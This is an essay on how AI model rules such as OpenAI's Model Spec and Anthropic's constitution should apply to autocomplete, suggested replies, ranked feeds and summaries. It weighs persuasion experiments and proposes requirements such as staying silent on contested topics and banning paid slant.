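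Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults in OpenAI's first Model Spec. In a later version, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the model should instead avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda. The change makes sense for chat, since a person who asks whether vaccines cause autism should get an answer that might change their mind. But the original default would suit autocomplete better, because a writer who stops typing for 750 milliseconds hasn't asked for such an answer.

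The word "agenda" also makes the rule too narrow, because a model can pick up a slant from its training data, and a company can fail to check for it, without either having an agenda. Anthropic's rule against selective emphasis has the same problem if it covers only deliberate attempts to mislead. For ambient features, both rules should cover the output's effects across many users, whether or not anyone intended them.

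With that change, the rule on selective emphasis may be the most useful one in either document. It covers both a review summary that leaves out the stuck shutter and autocomplete that mentions only the harms of social media. It can't apply to a ranking in the same way, because all a ranking does is emphasise some things over others. A company can only choose what its ranking emphasises and explain that choice.

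A passage in the new Model Spec fits ranked feeds surprisingly well. According to the text Mowshowitz quotes, GPT should help people reflect, but should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. A ranked feed does something similar whenever it shows a post because the user is likely to reply. The user hasn't asked for that post, and people in the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues often didn't want the political posts the system predicted they would react to. Autocomplete also acts on a prediction, but more mildly, because the writer can still decline the words.

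OpenAI illustrates the passage with an angry email that the user might later regret sending. In a chat, GPT can mention that possible regret, but a reply button that imitates the user's tone can only make the email quicker to send. In a heated exchange, it might be best for the button not to offer a reply.

### Rules that depend on a conversation

A chat assistant can explain its answer, ask what the user meant and say how sure it is, but an autocomplete suggestion shown in grey text after the cursor has no room for any of this. The August version of the Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which a three-word suggestion is too short to follow.

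Instead of expressing uncertainty, a feature can show nothing when the model's confidence is low. Explanations are harder to replace. A company could add a button marked "Why this suggestion?" and have the model generate an answer, but the model has only one writer's text and no record of what it offered everyone else. The answer would probably contain a plausible reason for that one suggestion and nothing useful about the slant across all of them. It would be more honest to link to published counts of what the feature suggests on contested subjects.

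This affects how a company should write its rules as well as what they contain. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgment in Claude, because judgment can adapt to new situations. But it accepts that clear rules work better when outsiders need to predict and evaluate behaviour, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate Claude.

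By those criteria, ambient features are good candidates for rules. An autocomplete model has a sentence fragment to work from, perhaps a second to respond, and no way to ask the writer a question. Even if each suggestion is well judged, the suggestions made to many writers can together have a slant.

### The four kinds of feature compared

| Feature | Does it assert anything? | Can the user notice it? | Can the effect be undone? | Who else is affected? | Which remedy has evidence? |
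|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing suggestion | Not in its own voice | The text, yes; the slant, rarely | The text, yes; telling people afterwards did not undo the shift in opinion | Readers of the text | Removing the slant from the suggestions |
| Suggested reply | Only on the user's behalf | The user can; the recipient usually can't | Only before sending | The recipient, whose own tone may change | Changing the tone of the suggestions |
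| Ranking | No | The order, yes; its effect, rarely | Partly, since followed accounts remain | People whose posts rise or sink | Moving hostile posts down |
| Summary | Yes | Yes, if the label is clear | Partly, by reading the originals | Reporters, reviewers and other sources | Reading reviews as well, in one experiment |

The evidence in the last column varies in quality. Hossain and colleagues tested a neutral assistant's effect on people's writing, but not on their opinions. Access to the original material helped with Amazon's reviews but did not cancel the effect of one-sided search summaries. Still, none of the four remedies relies on a notice. Three change the output, and the fourth shows the reader other material.

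### Persuasion by chatbots

Stricter rules for ambient features would be hard to justify if chatbots influenced people far more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments with about 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model to argue for a particular position. People then rated their agreement with statements on the issue on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

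Talking to GPT-4o shifted people's views 2.94 points more than reading a fixed message from it, a 41% larger effect. These figures imply a shift of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. For GPT-4.5, the advantage of conversation was 3.60 points, or 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A rule against falsehoods may therefore limit chatbots more than it limits autocomplete, which can influence people by selecting among true statements.

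The effects of ambient features look similar to those of the fixed message. If opinions on the British scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is only a guess, 7 points would be d = 0.23 and 10 points would be 0.33. Slanted autocomplete shifted opinions by about 0.2 in the 2023 experiment, and one-sided search summaries by about 0.25. The similarity makes sense, because neither feature can answer a reader's objections.

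Autocomplete had a larger effect in the experiment on school testing, where opinions moved by nearly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is roughly 12% of the scale's length, compared with 10% for the GPT-4o conversations. The questions were different, and people may care less about school tests than about most British political issues. Still, it would be rash to assume that a strongly slanted ambient feature has much less influence per contact than a chatbot. Real autocomplete is presumably much less slanted than the versions tested, but most chatbots aren't instructed to persuade anyone either.

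Ambient features probably reach more people who weren't looking for political advice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Only about one in 10,000 asked whom or what to vote for.

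A chatbot can only persuade people who talk to it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who talked to an AI that argued for a real petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who talked to an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers noted that it may be difficult to get people to engage like this outside a paid survey. Autocomplete doesn't have this problem because its users are already typing.

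Small effects on many people can add up to more than large effects on a few. If a chatbot moved 100,000 people by 10 points each, and autocomplete moved 20 million by 0.1 points, autocomplete would have twice the total effect. But if the standard deviation is 30 points, Lehr's rule implies that a trial would need about 1.4 million people in each group to detect a 0.1-point shift. An argument based only on reach can therefore justify almost any amount of worry, because no affordable experiment could refute it. A sensible first step would be for companies to publish the share of their suggestions that touch on politics, which none appears to have done.

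The petition experiments also show a weakness in tests that measure only opinions. The first experiment used 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the second used eight persuasion strategies. The combinations and strategies that changed people's attitudes most were not reliably the ones that got them to sign. An autocomplete feature could pass the release test on opinions and still affect what people do, so the test should probably also measure a real action, such as signing a petition.

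### Four positions on the right standard

A company could apply one standard to everything its models do. Anthropic comes closest to this in practice, since its constitution applies to its main Claude models wherever they are used, although the company hasn't argued specifically that autocomplete and chat deserve equal treatment. The best argument for a single standard is that it closes a loophole. If a chatbot may not push users towards one side of the abortion debate, a company shouldn't be able to get the same result by putting the model behind an "Explain this post" button.

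One objection to applying the chat rules unchanged is that rules about statements don't cover how often a model makes them. A broad rule such as "don't create false impressions" does cover frequency, but an engineer can't test a feature against it until someone has decided what to count. It seems right to apply the same values to every feature, but not the same tests.

The case for stricter rules starts from the premise that users of these features cannot guard against their influence. Jakesch and colleagues argue that companies need to monitor and engineer the opinions in language models more carefully, and Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum worry about tools that people have stopped noticing. Neither group proposes this exact standard, but both support its premise. A chatbot user has at least chosen the subject and can ask for the other side. An autocomplete user has often read the suggested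 argument before deciding whether to read it, and the recipient of a suggested reply has made no choice.

People who know they are talking to a persuasive AI still change their minds, and labels on a flattering chatbot didn't reduce its influence. If chat users can't guard themselves either, their awareness is a mostly theoretical advantage and a weaker reason for stricter rules on features people don't notice. Supporters of stricter rules can answer that consent matters even when it offers little protection. Someone who asks a chatbot about fracking has accepted that the answer may affect their view, while someone writing to a cousin about a new gas well has not. This answer is persuasive for political subjects, but it gives no reason to regulate a suggested email sign-off more tightly than a chatbot's medical advice.

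Others might favour lighter rules, because ambient features only predict what people would write and are easy to ignore. The European Commission has taken a similar approach by exempting autocomplete from one disclosure duty. Most suggestions are trivial, and burdensome rules could lead a small company to drop a feature that helps people who find typing difficult.

The claim that suggestions are easy to ignore is an assumption about behavior, and the evidence is against it for strongly slanted text, since opinions shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions. The best reply is that the researchers wrote those slants in deliberately, and a product without one may well have no measurable effect. That would justify lighter rules only after a company has checked its feature.

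The remaining position would set the standard according to a feature's measured influence and what is at stake. The Digital Services Act takes a somewhat similar approach to platforms, since its heaviest duties apply only to very large services and concern foreseeable harm. The main attraction of this position is that it matches the amount of testing to the risk. A tool that finishes sentences about delivery times would need only a quick check, while one that drafts letters to politicians would need a trial of its influence on users.

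Measurement is expensive, though, and the company holds most of the data. It could choose easy subjects or test only the average user. Each new version of the model might also need retesting. Starting with cheap output tests, as the release test does, would reduce the cost. Comparisons by outsiders would make cheating harder, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) offers a model for them. It randomly assigned people to chatbots from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI, and on one issue also compared the chatbots with a short video of a human advocate. A similar experiment with autocomplete from several companies would show whose suggestions influence people most, and whether they influence people more than an ordinary campaign video does.

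This fourth position looks the most sensible, but it isn't enough on its own, because nobody should need a randomised trial before removing a false headline. A few fixed rules have to apply whatever the measured effect, and choosing them is the difficult part.

### Five concrete requirements

Silence on contested topics would be a poor rule for a chatbot, and in the 2025 Model Spec OpenAI counted refusing to engage with controversial topics as a possible way of steering people. But it is one of the best options for autocomplete, because the writer only has to type a few more characters and keeps the chance to think first. If politics came up in email as often as it does in conversations with Claude, autocomplete would stay silent in about one message in 17, and the real share is probably lower.

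Someone still has to decide which topics are contested, and the filter could be slanted too. If it recognised "gun control" but missed "gun rights", only writers who used the second phrase would still get help. The company should therefore test the filter with matched phrases from both sides. Withholding output also can't work for a ranking, which has to put something first, and in search it could leave a reader who has a question about vaccines with worse sources than the summary would have used.

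Some good evidence for varying suggestions comes from search engines. Alternating the results for two candidates eliminated the search engine manipulation effect, in which biased rankings shift voters' preferences, while warnings had only reduced it. Google applies the same idea on a smaller scale by requiring Smart Reply to offer a refusal alongside two acceptances, although it measured only how often people tapped the suggestions.

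Each writer has to see varied suggestions, because suggestions that balance out across all users can still be one-sided for every one of them. Showing everyone suggestions in both directions gives them more to read, and it works badly for questions of fact, where one direction is wrong.

Labeling text as AI-generated helps people assign responsibility for a false headline or a long drafted message. But such labels shouldn't be justified as protection against slanted text, because warnings did little in the autocomplete experiments.

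Opt-in mainly reduces how many people a feature reaches. In published studies, defaults change the share of people who end up with an option by an average of about 27 percentage points, so a feature that 80% of people would keep might be used by only about half if they had to turn it on. Those who turned it on would see the same suggestions. Opt-in does nothing for recipients, and some people would miss a useful feature only because they never open the settings. Opt-in makes most sense where errors are serious and the original is easy to see, as with news alerts. For ordinary autocomplete, testing the product and giving it a prominent off switch would probably do more good.

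A ban on **paid slant** is the easiest of the five to defend. If a coffee chain paid a keyboard company to complete "Let's meet at" with its name, the sender would save a few letters, but the recipient would see a friend's suggestion with no sign that anyone had paid for it. An advertisement in a feed can carry a label because it remains a separate item, whereas a paid phrase loses any label once the writer accepts it, so no disclosure would reach the recipient.

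The ban should cover text in the user's voice and the wording of summaries. Feeds could still carry labelled advertisements, but a paid boost for an ordinary post, such as the advantage X gives to replies from Premium subscribers, should carry a label too. These rules don't need an experiment to justify them, because the payment shows that someone expects the words to influence people. Inspectors could check compliance by reading contracts, which is far simpler than measuring a slant.

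A company can favour itself without being paid to. Google once kept the names of its business rivals out of its predictive text, and a rule that covered only outside money would have allowed that. Anthropic has a better rule for Claude, that the company's own interests should get no special weight in Claude's advice. Anyone could test autocomplete against this rule by typing "I switched to" and seeing which companies' products the software suggests.
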